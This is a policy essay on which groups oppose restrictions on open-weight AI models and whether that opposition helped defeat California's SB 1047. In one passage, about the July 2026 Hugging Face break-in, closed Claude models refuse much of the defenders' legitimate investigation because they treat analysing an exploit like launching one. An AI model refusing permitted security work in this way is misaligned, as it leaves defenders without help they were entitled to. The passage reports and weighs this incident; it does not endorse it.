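Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who advised the Biden White House on technology, signed the joint letter. In July 2026 he told Axios (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*) that he was "very worried" about losing access to all the Chinese models, which would be a "big problem for doing research". Most of the capable open models are Chinese, so a rule aimed at Beijing could deprive American academics of the main models they study. Venkatasubramanian does not oppose regulation, and he helped write the White House's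 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which called for testing before deployment and for independent evaluation. Safety advocates would benefit from his support.

Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, calls open models a "lifeline" for academic research, including his own. But in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) complains that self-interest drives every side of the debate, and he takes the safety argument seriously. He writes that safeguards on closed models can fail, but that there is still a difference between leaving a pistol on the table and locking it in a cabinet. He thinks regulation is probably easier when a few large companies build the models, and that it helps to have someone to hold liable when a model hacks into your system. After the July attack, for example, Hugging Face could turn to OpenAI.

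Artzi also asks who will keep paying for open models. Volunteers can write software in their spare time, but training a large model takes expensive hardware and a lot of electricity. If Chinese developers have trained their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), then closed companies have in effect paid for part of that training. Academics depend on developers who may stop publishing weights even if no law requires it.

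Other academics find open weights inadequate. In *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the institute's director, James Landay, calls them mere "open distribution". He wants developers to publish the training code and either the training data or a thorough account of it. Without these, he argues, researchers cannot study how the data shapes a model's cultural assumptions or audit how fairly it represents different populations. He also wants universities to build leading-edge systems themselves.

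Landay is also inclined to oppose early restrictions on open weights, but his main demand is for disclosure. A safety law could partly meet this demand by requiring large developers to describe their training data to independent researchers. Meeting it fully would be much harder, because a developer who published a dangerous model's data and code would give away even more than the weights.

Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, likewise calls open-weight models "a nice first step" towards research that does not depend on the large companies. His colleague Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, warns that people who want an alternative to those companies agree on the means but not the ends. He sees a precedent in the free software movement, which set out to give computer users freedom and ended up mostly serving developers. His warning applies to all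 four groups, whose support for open weights does not give them a common position on anything else.

Some researchers favour restrictions. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has compared releasing the weights of large models to selling nuclear weapons at Radio Shack. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that some future models may be too dangerous to release, and that developers can pursue many of the benefits of openness by other means. Distinguished professors would therefore still testify for a safety bill that restricted open weights, though probably fewer of those who work with open models every day.

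One of those other means is to let approved researchers study a closed model's internals under supervision. This would meet many of the needs of interpretability research without requiring the company to publish anything. But CDT warned in its own comment to the inquiry, *NTIA's Request for Comment regarding Dual-Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), that companies have a record of blocking research that makes them look bad. Academics therefore have good reason to distrust an arrangement in which the company chooses who gets access. A law could give that choice to someone else. If academics still objected, it would suggest that they want publication for its own sake, but I expect many of them would accept.

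### Developers, with and without something to sell

EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab that trains and publishes its own models, told the inquiry that restricting open weights would have significant drawbacks and comparatively little benefit, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*. The lab argued that people close to a model's use should control it. An office that handles government benefits, for instance, can watch how the model behaves and check the training data for signs that it is unsuitable. The Open Source Initiative campaigns for openness and picked the comments it found compelling, so its list is not a fair sample of the 332 comments.

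Some open-model developers share much of the safety movement's concern and mainly dispute the remedy. Connor Leahy, who co-founded the open-model developer EleutherAI, became a prominent campaigner against building superintelligence. EleutherAI researchers also helped develop the method of filtering dangerous material out of training data.

Hugging Face is a company that makes its money by hosting other people's models and data. In its comment, Hugging Face (2024) described its work as making AI accessible to researchers for responsible development. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, it asked for standards based on existing good practice and safety requirements for both developing and deploying models. Hugging Face was therefore offering to accept some rules, though the summary does not make clear whether it wanted them in law.

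The July 2026 attack gave the company a practical argument for open weights. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* describes how the company's staff first asked two closed Claude models to help investigate the break-in. The models refused much of the work because their guardrails treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one. The staff then used a version of the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, which helped. This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that will not refuse, but weaker evidence that everyone should have one. Closed companies could relax their guardrails for verified security teams, and a model that will not refuse also helps attackers.

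Nathan Lambert and Kevin Xu, who both write newsletters about AI, make the general case against a ban in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (2026). They argue that students learn to program with free tools, that inventors can try out ideas without a large bill, and that free products keep monopolies in check, as Linux did with Windows. They say that start-ups now use open models because they cannot afford Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices. They also expect restrictions aimed at China to push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

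Most of their examples come from software, and they quote the programmers' saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The comparison fails on an important point. Programmers can read source code, find a mistake and send everyone the fix, but nobody can read a model's weights in that way, and a corrected model does not replace the copies already in circulation. The joint letter, CDT's comment and Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) also rely on the comparison, and all cite a finding that 96 percent of the codebases in one review contained open-source code. That figure shows how much the economy depends on open-source software, but it is little evidence about the risks of open weights.

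Lambert and Xu concede that the security implications of frontier open models are worth monitoring, but they do not explain what the government should do if monitoring finds something alarming. A safety advocate who wants their support could start with that question, since someone who agrees to look for a danger may also agree to act on it.

They wrote the piece as a newspaper op-ed and published it themselves after many outlets turned it down. Volunteers and newsletter writers can tell a legislator that a rule is technically unworkable, and other programmers listen to them, but they have little other influence. Small firms have more conventional political appeal because they employ people in every district. Businesses that build products on other companies' models told CDT that closed providers keep changing their models and terms of service, which makes it hard to honour contracts with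 clients. These firms need a steady supply of models, but they have no obvious reason to oppose testing duties for the largest developers unless those duties cut off the supply.

Large companies support open weights for different reasons. Artzi points out that Nvidia, which sells AI chips, gains when many customers train and run models and none is big enough to design its own chips. Economists call this strategy commoditising a complement, which means making one product cheap so that people buy more of whatever goes with it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the inquiry to be wary of warnings about open models from AI companies that want protection from competitors. Databricks, which helps businesses run models on their own data, wanted regulators to put most duties on whoever deploys a model and to allow open weights even at the frontier. Meta asked for common standards for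 assessing risks.

These companies can pay for lobbyists and advertising, which the volunteers cannot. But they support open weights only while doing so is profitable, and a company that started selling closed models instead could change sides. Legislators may have trouble telling the two kinds of developer apart because both often sign the same documents. ComplexDiscovery lists Mozilla and the Linux Foundation alongside Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta as signers of a July 2026 industry letter on open weights.

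### Civil-liberties groups

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) values openness mainly because it helps to expose discrimination. It submitted a comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), with the Center for American Progress, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and the National Fair Housing Alliance. The comment describes a tool that the federal prison system uses to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. Its developers trained it on records of who was arrested again or returned to custody, which partly reflect where the police make arrests. The comment also describes a Pennsylvania county's tool for deciding which families to investigate for child neglect. Outsiders needed details of the tools' data and design to find the problems with them.

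The four groups nonetheless rejected a broad exemption for open models. An employer who screens job applicants with an open model can discriminate as easily as one who uses a closed model, so the groups wanted both to face audits. They asked regulators to base any duties for open developers on what those developers control. They also doubted the motives of large companies, which may take advantage of outsiders' work on an open model and then close it. Their comment is about civil rights, and they do not argue that publishing weights is a form of free speech.

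The ACLU already wants independent testing and public explanations of how AI systems work, which makes it a more natural ally for some safety laws than its name might suggest. It has said much less about whether anyone should publish a model that could help build a weapon, so a safety group would be wrong to count it as a firm opponent of restrictions. A law that fully exempted open models might even lose some of the ACLU's goodwill.

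EFF is more directly committed to the freedom to publish. It signed the joint letter, and after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's closed models in June 2026, it published *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*. In that post, Noble and McSherry (2026) argued that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns as older attempts to restrict encryption. They thought export controls were especially easy to abuse when the government applies them without clear standards. But they accepted that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI "may ultimately justify limited regulations", provided the rules are rational and treat everyone alike.

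EFF has other priorities too. Two weeks earlier, its senior policy analyst Matthew Guariglia testified to a House subcommittee on AI and cybersecurity. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, Guariglia (2026) focuses mainly on government surveillance. AI can combine location data, social media posts and purchase records into a detailed picture of someone's religion, politics and health, without a warrant. He noted that the Pentagon had pressed Anthropic to allow its technology to be used for all purposes, including mass surveillance. He asked Congress for more transparency and carefully targeted laws.

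His testimony suggests another reason for civil libertarians to dislike a ban on open weights, although EFF objects to restricting models mainly on free-speech grounds. People can pass a file between private computers, so officials enforcing a ban would have to watch websites, downloads or the computers themselves. This worry is serious if the law forbids possessing a model, but much less so if it only forbids large companies to publish one. If all models were closed, people's conversations with AI would also be stored on the servers of a few companies, where the government could demand them.

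EFF would be valuable in a legislative fight. It has challenged laws in court for decades. Guariglia told Congress that it has more than 30,000 dues-paying members and gets less than five percent of its funding from corporate sponsors, so opponents could not easily dismiss it as a front for Anthropic. It has also sided with many safety advocates against federal preemption, which would override state AI laws. In its letter opposing preemption, EFF complained that a moratorium would favour "a few, deep-pocketed companies looking to set their own rules". Leading the Future's founders had wanted such a moratorium.

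The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, appears to have taken no position on publishing model weights. It is concerned with laws about what people make with AI. FIRE's *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026) lists 14 states with bills that would make some AI depictions of politicians a crime. In its January 2026 poll of 1,000 Americans, 92 percent thought it at least somewhat important that governments protect free speech when they regulate AI. The poll does not show that the public would object to restricting open weights, because the question did not mention them and almost anyone would say yes to protecting free speech.

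### Are model weights speech?

The argument that code is speech goes back to the 1990s, when the US government restricted the export of encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program and a paper describing it, but the State Department refused permission for both. EFF represented him in court, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that source code, the text programmers write, was speech because cryptographers use it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before publication, which American courts hardly ever allow.

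The ruling is weaker than its reputation, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government settled before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also ruled that source code was speech, and said the government had to show that the harms it feared were "real, not merely conjectural". But a court can accept that code is speech and still restrict it, as one did in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) when it upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs.

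CDT admits that weights differ from source code because no human can read them, and that courts might find this difference important. But it argues that weights may deserve more protection than encryption software, because they reflect the vast amount of human language or imagery in the training data and a user can "read" them by running the model to produce text or pictures. American law protects the right to receive information as well as the right to speak.

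Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, disagrees that the First Amendment generally protects the distribution of model weights. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), he argues that courts protected source code because people use it to explain ideas to each other. He says weights mainly tell a machine what to compute, and even a skilled engineer learns nothing from looking at billions of them. He borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of a new padlock, which is not speech even if handing it to someone is the best way to explain it.

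Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. Publishing weights to protest regulation would be a form of expression, though the government could still restrict it for an important enough reason. A restriction might also violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game. He thinks this second exception rarely matters because most people use closed models and don't need the weights. He supports open models as a matter of policy and rejects only the constitutional claim.

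He is persuasive about publishers, since very few people release weights to tell a colleague something, but less so about users. A closed model may refuse a lawful request, and its owner can see what people ask and can withdraw the model, so it is not always an adequate substitute for open weights. The argument matters to legislators whoever is right, because a plausible constitutional challenge can delay a law for years.

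CDT does not conclude that all regulation is forbidden. It ranks the options by how likely a court is to strike them down:

| Type of rule | CDT's view of the constitutional risk |
|---|---|
| A licence before publishing weights | Highest; it needs clear criteria, deadlines and quick review by a court |
| Compulsory disclosure about a model | Lower if it covers facts about how the model works and applies to commercial developers |
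| Compulsory risk assessments | Lower if they concern what a model can do and leave aside the opinions it may express |
| Rules for particular uses, such as hiring or housing | Little or none |

On this ranking, the conditional release that most safety groups favour would be hard to defend in court if a government agency had to approve each model. A blanket ban would presumably be even harder to defend, since it gives developers no criteria to meet. CDT thinks a court is more likely to accept liability after publication, but many open developers fear that liability. Safety advocates who redesigned a bill to satisfy the civil-liberties lawyers could end up with one that developers liked even less.

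CDT also left room for stricter rules later. It saw no evidence in 2024 that open models added much to the risk of biological or other such weapons, but it did not rule out that future models would. It wanted the government to develop better tests and watch for models that significantly increased the risk. Its reasoning therefore allows for restrictions on a particular model if safety advocates bring strong evidence of that risk.

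### Libertarians

Safety advocates who oppose every frontier open-weight release can lose votes and endorsements only from people who might otherwise accept a narrow law. Libertarians who would never support an AI safety law may still fight harder against one because of a dispute over open weights. Most of the main libertarian and free-market think tanks seem to be in this group.

The clearest libertarian objection came from the Reason Foundation. In *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024), it told the inquiry that developers should decide for themselves how open to be, and that there was no evidence of specific risks beyond those of closed models. It suggested that policymakers work with industry on standard ways to detect AI output and evaluate AI systems. It asked NTIA not to recommend restrictions "at this time", a phrase NTIA later used too, which leaves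 a little room for a change of mind. The foundation's magazine has since attacked a bill to ban superintelligence.

The R Street Institute, which signed the joint letter, makes a more practical objection. Its *Model Panic* argues that restricting a model does not restrict what people can do. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Within weeks, two security firms reported that they had achieved comparable results on the same code by using several older open models together. R Street also blames American restrictions for driving users towards Chinese models.

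The experiment is less reassuring than R Street makes it sound. Finding flaws in code is easier when another model has already shown they are there. If old open models can match Mythos, they are also more dangerous than their test scores suggest, which a safety advocate could cite as well. R Street also says that GLM-5.2 performs within one percentage point of the leading American models, but it scored well behind them on other tests, including CAISI's on hacking.

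R Street accepts that open models carry risks. It supports government investment in ways to check models for tampering and "clear voluntary federal guidelines", but nearly every law that safety advocates want would be compulsory. R Street might be persuaded to stay neutral on a modest reporting requirement, but it would probably not campaign for one.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) applies economic reasoning to regulation. Its director of innovation policy wrote its comment to the inquiry, *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Stout, 2024), which offered recommendations for "innovative and responsible" AI. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, ICLE demanded solid evidence before the government intervenes. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) proposed that instead of restricting weights, policy should focus on the companies that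 sell access to models, because they see who opens accounts, how customers pay and what they ask for. In economic terms, these companies are often the "least-cost avoiders", the parties who can prevent misuse at the lowest cost.

Stout makes a good case about distillation, where a rival sends a closed model millions of requests and trains on the answers. The company receiving the requests is well placed to notice. His proposal does much less about someone who misuses an open model at home, because no company is watching. He answers that defenders need cheap open models too. He adds that the closed labs should show they can contain their own systems before they ask for limits on anyone else's, which is a fair demand after the Hugging Face attack.

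He also doubts that the president could ban a free model file under existing law. Sanctions on a Chinese developer would stop American firms from supplying it, but would not stop an American from downloading its model. Published software generally falls outside the export rules. The main emergency-powers statute exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Congress could remove most of these obstacles to an executive order with a new statute.

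The Cato Institute, probably the best-known libertarian think tank in Washington, has long argued against broad new AI regulation, but a formal Cato position on open-weight frontier models is hard to find. It would be unlikely to support a safety law whatever its position on them.

Someone who cares mainly about free markets could either support or oppose open weights. Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works for OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because, he argued, they discourage investment in better ones. He also feared that the state would end up providing AI as a public service. Stout replied that free software such as Linux has supported many profitable businesses.

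Think tanks can supply friendly legislators with arguments, witnesses and draft amendments, and Republican offices in particular pay attention to them. These particular think tanks were unlikely to endorse a binding safety law, so offending them hurts the coalition mostly by making them work harder against it. The libertarians Ngo described, by contrast, were individuals who had not yet taken a side. A law limited to the largest developers, with clear criteria and no power to license publication, would have a better chance of winning their support.

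The table summarises the positions. The last column is a judgement of how likely each group would be to support, or at least tolerate, a frontier AI law that left most open models alone.

| Group | Core objection | Rule it might accept | Likely movability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | Losing the models they study | Testing and disclosure, with guaranteed access for researchers | High |
| Volunteer developers and small firms | Losing affordable models, or facing duties they cannot meet | Shared safety standards and monitoring of frontier models | Moderate |
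| Large companies that benefit from open weights | Damage to their main business | Common standards, with most duties on deployers | Low to moderate, depending on profits |
| EFF and CDT | Government control over publication | Narrow rules based on evidence, with review by a court | Moderate |
| ACLU | Losing a way to expose discrimination | Independent audits of open and closed models alike | High for audits, unclear for catastrophic risks |
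| FIRE | Laws against AI-assisted expression | No known position on weights | Unknown |
| Libertarian think tanks | Regulation without proof of harm | Voluntary guidelines and better security at closed labs | Low |

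## Did the open-source issue sink California's SB 1047?

People who wrote to NTIA in 2024 were mostly commenting on rules that did not exist yet, but California already had a draft bill. That February, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Opponents had complained since the spring that it would cripple open-source AI. The bill never banned open weights, but if hostility to open weights drives away allies of safety laws, SB 1047 should have lost some allies that way.

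### What the bill would have required

The version that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, counted as the developer of a new covered model. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

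These limits were high. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, the strongest open model when the legislature voted, so the bill would not have covered it. It also would not have covered Kimi K2.5, whose training in 2026 took about 6 percent of the operations limit. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, roughly estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost $70 million. At that price, Kimi K2.5 would have cost about $4 million to train, which is far below the bill's cost limit, so the agency could not have brought it under the law just by lowering the operations limit.

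The bill required developers to guard against "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes by a model acting with little human supervision, as well as other equally grave harms. Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere.

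Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy of it, and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to build in safeguards. The bill would have banned releasing a model, whether or not its weights were open, if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

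Reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence law, means doing what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation. A court would have looked at the quality of the developer's protocol, whether staff had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies. No agency had to approve a release in advance. The attorney general could sue afterwards, but could generally seek fines from a developer only if a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill capped the fine for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, or about $10 million for the smallest covered model. A court could also award damages.

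The shutdown duty applied to training and to models "controlled by a developer", so developers had no duty to shut down copies that other people had downloaded. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, complained in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that this gave open models a "free exception" that undermined the purpose of the rule.

The duty of care extended further, to "covered model derivatives", which included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies that someone had altered without enough fine-tuning to become the new developer. A company that published weights therefore had to consider what other people might do to the model, including removing its safeguards, and its protocol had to describe how its tests accounted for this. Because removing safeguards is cheap, a company whose model could really help someone build a weapon might have been unable to publish the weights and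 still show reasonable care.

The bill did limit this responsibility. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that a developer would be liable for a criminal's modified copy only if the original model had materially helped, and not if the criminal could as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. Nathan Calvin, who wrote the overview, was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, CAIS's lobbying arm and one of the bill's three sponsors.

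SB 1047 was therefore a version of conditional release in which the developer judged the risk and could later be held liable in court. In practice, it would have nearly banned open models with dangerous capabilities, but it put no duty on the developers of the small and medium-sized models that most people downloaded. Someone who expected the largest open models to soon become dangerous had reason to see the bill as a serious restriction.

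### Changes for open-source developers

In the spring, open-source developers had better grounds for complaint. The bill at that time defined a shutdown as stopping all copies of a model on computers in the possession of "a person", which could mean anyone. It also did not say how much fine-tuning would end the original developer's responsibility for a model. Mowshowitz considered this the bill's biggest flaw, because a company that published weights could have been liable for quite different models that others later built from them.

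Wiener agreed to fix both problems. Transformer's *Wiener* reports his promise that the shutdown rule would apply only to models in the developer's possession, and that developers would not be responsible for models that others had significantly fine-tuned. He said he wanted the law to be "light touch". The first changes came on 5 June, two weeks after the Senate passed the bill.

| Version | Which copies a developer had to be able to shut down | When a modified model became someone else's responsibility |
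|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | Copies in the possession of "a person" | Never, if it derived from the original |
| 5 June | Copies in the developer's own possession or control | After fine-tuning with more than 25 percent of the original computation |
| 20 June | Copies the developer controlled | After fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations |
| August | Copies the developer controlled, in clearer wording | After fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations that cost more than $10 million |

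The switch to a fixed number in late June hardly mattered for the smallest covered models, because a quarter of 10^26 is 2.5 × 10^25, which was already close to the new limit. For a model ten times larger, the switch released the original developer from responsibility after about an eighth as much fine-tuning as before. The August dollar limit mainly protected the people doing the fine-tuning. No agency could lower it, so a small firm or university lab that spent less than $10 million adapting a model would never have had duties under the law.

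Open-source developers got other concessions too. The June text reserved them a seat on the board that would oversee the law. In August Wiener moved CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, to the University of California so it could support academic and open-source research. He also dropped a proposed new regulator, removed the threat of perjury charges, and replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with the more familiar "reasonable care".

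Some of these changes weakened the bill for everyone. The spring version had also covered cheaper models if they were likely to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The June version dropped that test and added the $100 million minimum. This dismayed Mowshowitz, because $100 million buys more computation every year and developers learn to use it better, so increasingly capable models would have fallen outside the bill. The change also made it nearly impossible to argue that the bill would directly regulate academics or small start-ups. Mowshowitz called that claim "Obvious Nonsense" and asked which critics would keep repeating it.

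### How Fei-Fei Li's objection reached Newsom

The earliest organised opposition came mostly from business. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 18 June, lists the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, among the bill's opponents. That month the incubator Y Combinator sent a protest letter signed by more than a hundred start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill all summer, and Google and Meta also opposed it.

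The committee's staff were already irritated by talk of a ban. They wrote that the bill had caused much "commentary, consternation, and misconception", and that open-source developers could "rest easy" because the models they downloaded would not contain a kill switch. But their summary of the bill applied the words "controlled by a developer" only to derivatives of a model, not to the model itself. The staff were right, because a downloaded copy counted as a derivative, but readers had to combine two definitions to see this. The final version of the bill applied the words to both models and derivatives.

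On 6 August, Fei-Fei Li published an op-ed against the bill in Fortune. Li is a Stanford computer scientist whose ImageNet collection of labelled pictures helped start the modern boom in AI. She argued that the bill would punish developers for what others did with their models, make programmers afraid to build on open models by requiring a kill switch, and hurt academic research.

Her point about the kill switch was mostly wrong by then, since developers did not have to be able to shut down copies that others had downloaded. Her point about liability was stronger, because the duty of care did extend to modified copies. She was also right that a law could hurt academics without applying to them. Universities do not spend $100 million training a model, but their researchers may depend on one that cost Meta that much, and the law might have made Meta hesitate to publish it. It is hard to know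 how likely that was.

Politicians soon took up the objection. On 15 August eight California Democrats in Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, urged Newsom in a letter to veto the bill if it passed. Members of Congress rarely intervene in state bills. They repeated the argument that liability for other people's use would discourage open releases. A day later Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", cited the concerns of Lofgren and other colleagues, and named Li as California's leading AI academic.

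The letter went out on the day Wiener's August amendments were announced, so its objections were to the older text. Lofgren was not satisfied with the amended text either. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, in the newsletter From the New World, quotes her saying that the "problematic core concerns remain", and that liability for downstream use would still harm open-source development. She had read the bill correctly on this point. The newsletter's own complaint, that the fines would bankrupt any individual or small company, is harder to defend, because only those who spent at least $10 million on one model would have counted as developers.

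Supporters of the bill pointed out that Li had a financial interest. She had recently founded World Labs, a start-up valued at more than $1 billion, whose backers included Andreessen Horowitz. Her op-ed did not mention this, which was a real fault in an article that politicians then treated as independent expert advice. But World Labs was unlikely to train a covered model soon, and Li had argued for years that universities needed more access to AI, so she may well have written the same thing without the investment. On the bill's side, CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, had a similar problem. He had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety services, and gave up his stake after critics suggested that the law would bring it customers.

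Other objections came from people who develop or study open models. In August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face sent joint comments on the bill and its risks to open development, and professors and students at the University of California signed a letter opposing it. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, campaigned against it in articles and newsletters. Safety advocates would have wanted people like these as witnesses, and several of these critics had told NTIA only months earlier that they could accept some rules.

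### The supporters

Academics were divided, though. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, quoted Geoffrey Hinton calling the bill "a very sensible approach". Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, defended it in his own op-ed, also in Fortune. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them in a letter to Newsom. Legislators could easily find expert support for voting either way.

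The bill's sponsors were CAIS's lobbying arm, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power. The Service Employees International Union and the National Organization for Women supported it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than a hundred people from film and television, including Jane Fonda and Pedro Pascal, urged Newsom to sign it. In September, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would probably have had to comply, also supported the bill.

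Anthropic had asked for amendments in July and got several of them. The Verge's *California legislature passes sweeping AI safety bill* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Though mild, this endorsement shows that the August changes made at least one company more favorable to the bill.

The bill's supporters included unions, actors, a women's organisation, famous scientists and one of the richest men in the world. The coalition mainly lacked people who built open models, who were best placed to rebut the claim that the bill would destroy open source.

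### The votes and the veto

The bill passed every vote it faced, and no senator voted against it in committee that spring. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the full record.

| Date in 2024 | Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Senate | 32 | 1 |
| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee | 8 | 0 |
| 2 July | Assembly judiciary committee | 9 | 1 |
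| 15 August | Assembly appropriations committee | 11 | 3 |
| 28 August | Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Senate, agreeing to the Assembly's changes | 30 | 9 |

Opposition grew over the summer even as the bill became milder, with Senate votes against it rising from one to nine. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) shows that nine Republicans and seven Democrats voted no, while two Republicans voted yes. Fifteen members did not vote, which in Sacramento is often a way to oppose a bill from one's own party without voting against it. The votes do not show which argument persuaded anyone, and by August legislators had heard from Google and Meta as well as from Li.

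Overriding a veto in California takes two thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly. Newsom's veto would probably have stood even with those six votes, because the legislature had not overridden any governor in more than forty years.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He thought regulating only the largest and most expensive ones could give people a "false sense of security", because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether people used it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

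Newsom began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that it might need its own rules if Congress did nothing. He did not mention open source, weights, downloaded copies or the shutdown duty in the message.

Open-source developers said the bill covered too much, and Wiener responded by raising the limits so that it covered only a few giant companies. Newsom's main reason for the veto was that it covered only those giants. A law that regulated small, specialised models, as his reasoning implied, would have covered far more open developers than SB 1047. Rules about how people use a model might suit those developers better, since the duties would fall on the hospital or bank using it. But Mowshowitz objected in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*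 that nobody can enforce such rules on a system's users.

### Did open source decide it?

Newsom's veto message was a public justification and may have left out what mattered most. Twelve days before the veto, at Salesforce's annual conference, he said he was worried about the bill's "chilling effect", particularly on the open-source community. This is the best direct evidence that the open-source issue affected him. He also talked about California's competitiveness and said he could not address every hypothetical risk.

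Newsom's choice of advisers suggests that the academics mattered too. When he announced the veto, he said that Li would help the state develop better guardrails, along with Jennifer Chayes, a Berkeley dean, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Vetoing a safety bill after lobbying from Google and Andreessen Horowitz would have made Newsom look bought, but with Li's support he could present the veto as a choice for better science. Pelosi's statement had given other Democrats similar political cover six weeks earlier.

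Andrew Ng credited the people who had fought for open source. In his newsletter after the veto, he thanked the experts, engineers and activists who had worked against the bill, and wrote that open source had come closer to a major blow than many people realised. As a leader of the campaign he knew it well, but the winners of a political fight tend to overrate their own part in it. He also had business interests in AI, since he runs a fund that builds AI start-ups and sits on Amazon's board. His account is good evidence that open source brought people into the campaign, but he was in no better position than other outsiders to know why Newsom vetoed the bill.

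Several of the most powerful opponents had no stake in open weights. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, names OpenAI among the Silicon Valley companies that resisted the bill. OpenAI, whose main products were closed, argued that Congress should make rules for frontier AI and that a state law might drive companies and engineers out of California. Google, another opponent, also kept its best models closed. The Chamber of Commerce opposes many new duties on business, whatever the industry.

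If Wiener had exempted open models completely in the spring, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face would have had little reason to object, and Li would have lost most of her argument. Meta might have softened its opposition. OpenAI, Google and the trade groups would still have opposed the bill, and could have added that it now gave Meta an unfair advantage. Newsom's stated objection would have been stronger, because the law would have left out even more models. He might have signed it anyway, since he would have had less academic support for a veto, but he plainly took seriously the bigger companies' case about jobs and competitiveness.

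The open-source issue therefore probably helped defeat SB 1047 without being enough to defeat it alone. It gave opponents a respectable argument and respectable people to make it. It is uncertain whether Newsom would have vetoed the bill without them, and someone who thinks governors care a lot about looking independent of industry could reasonably give the professors' opposition more weight.

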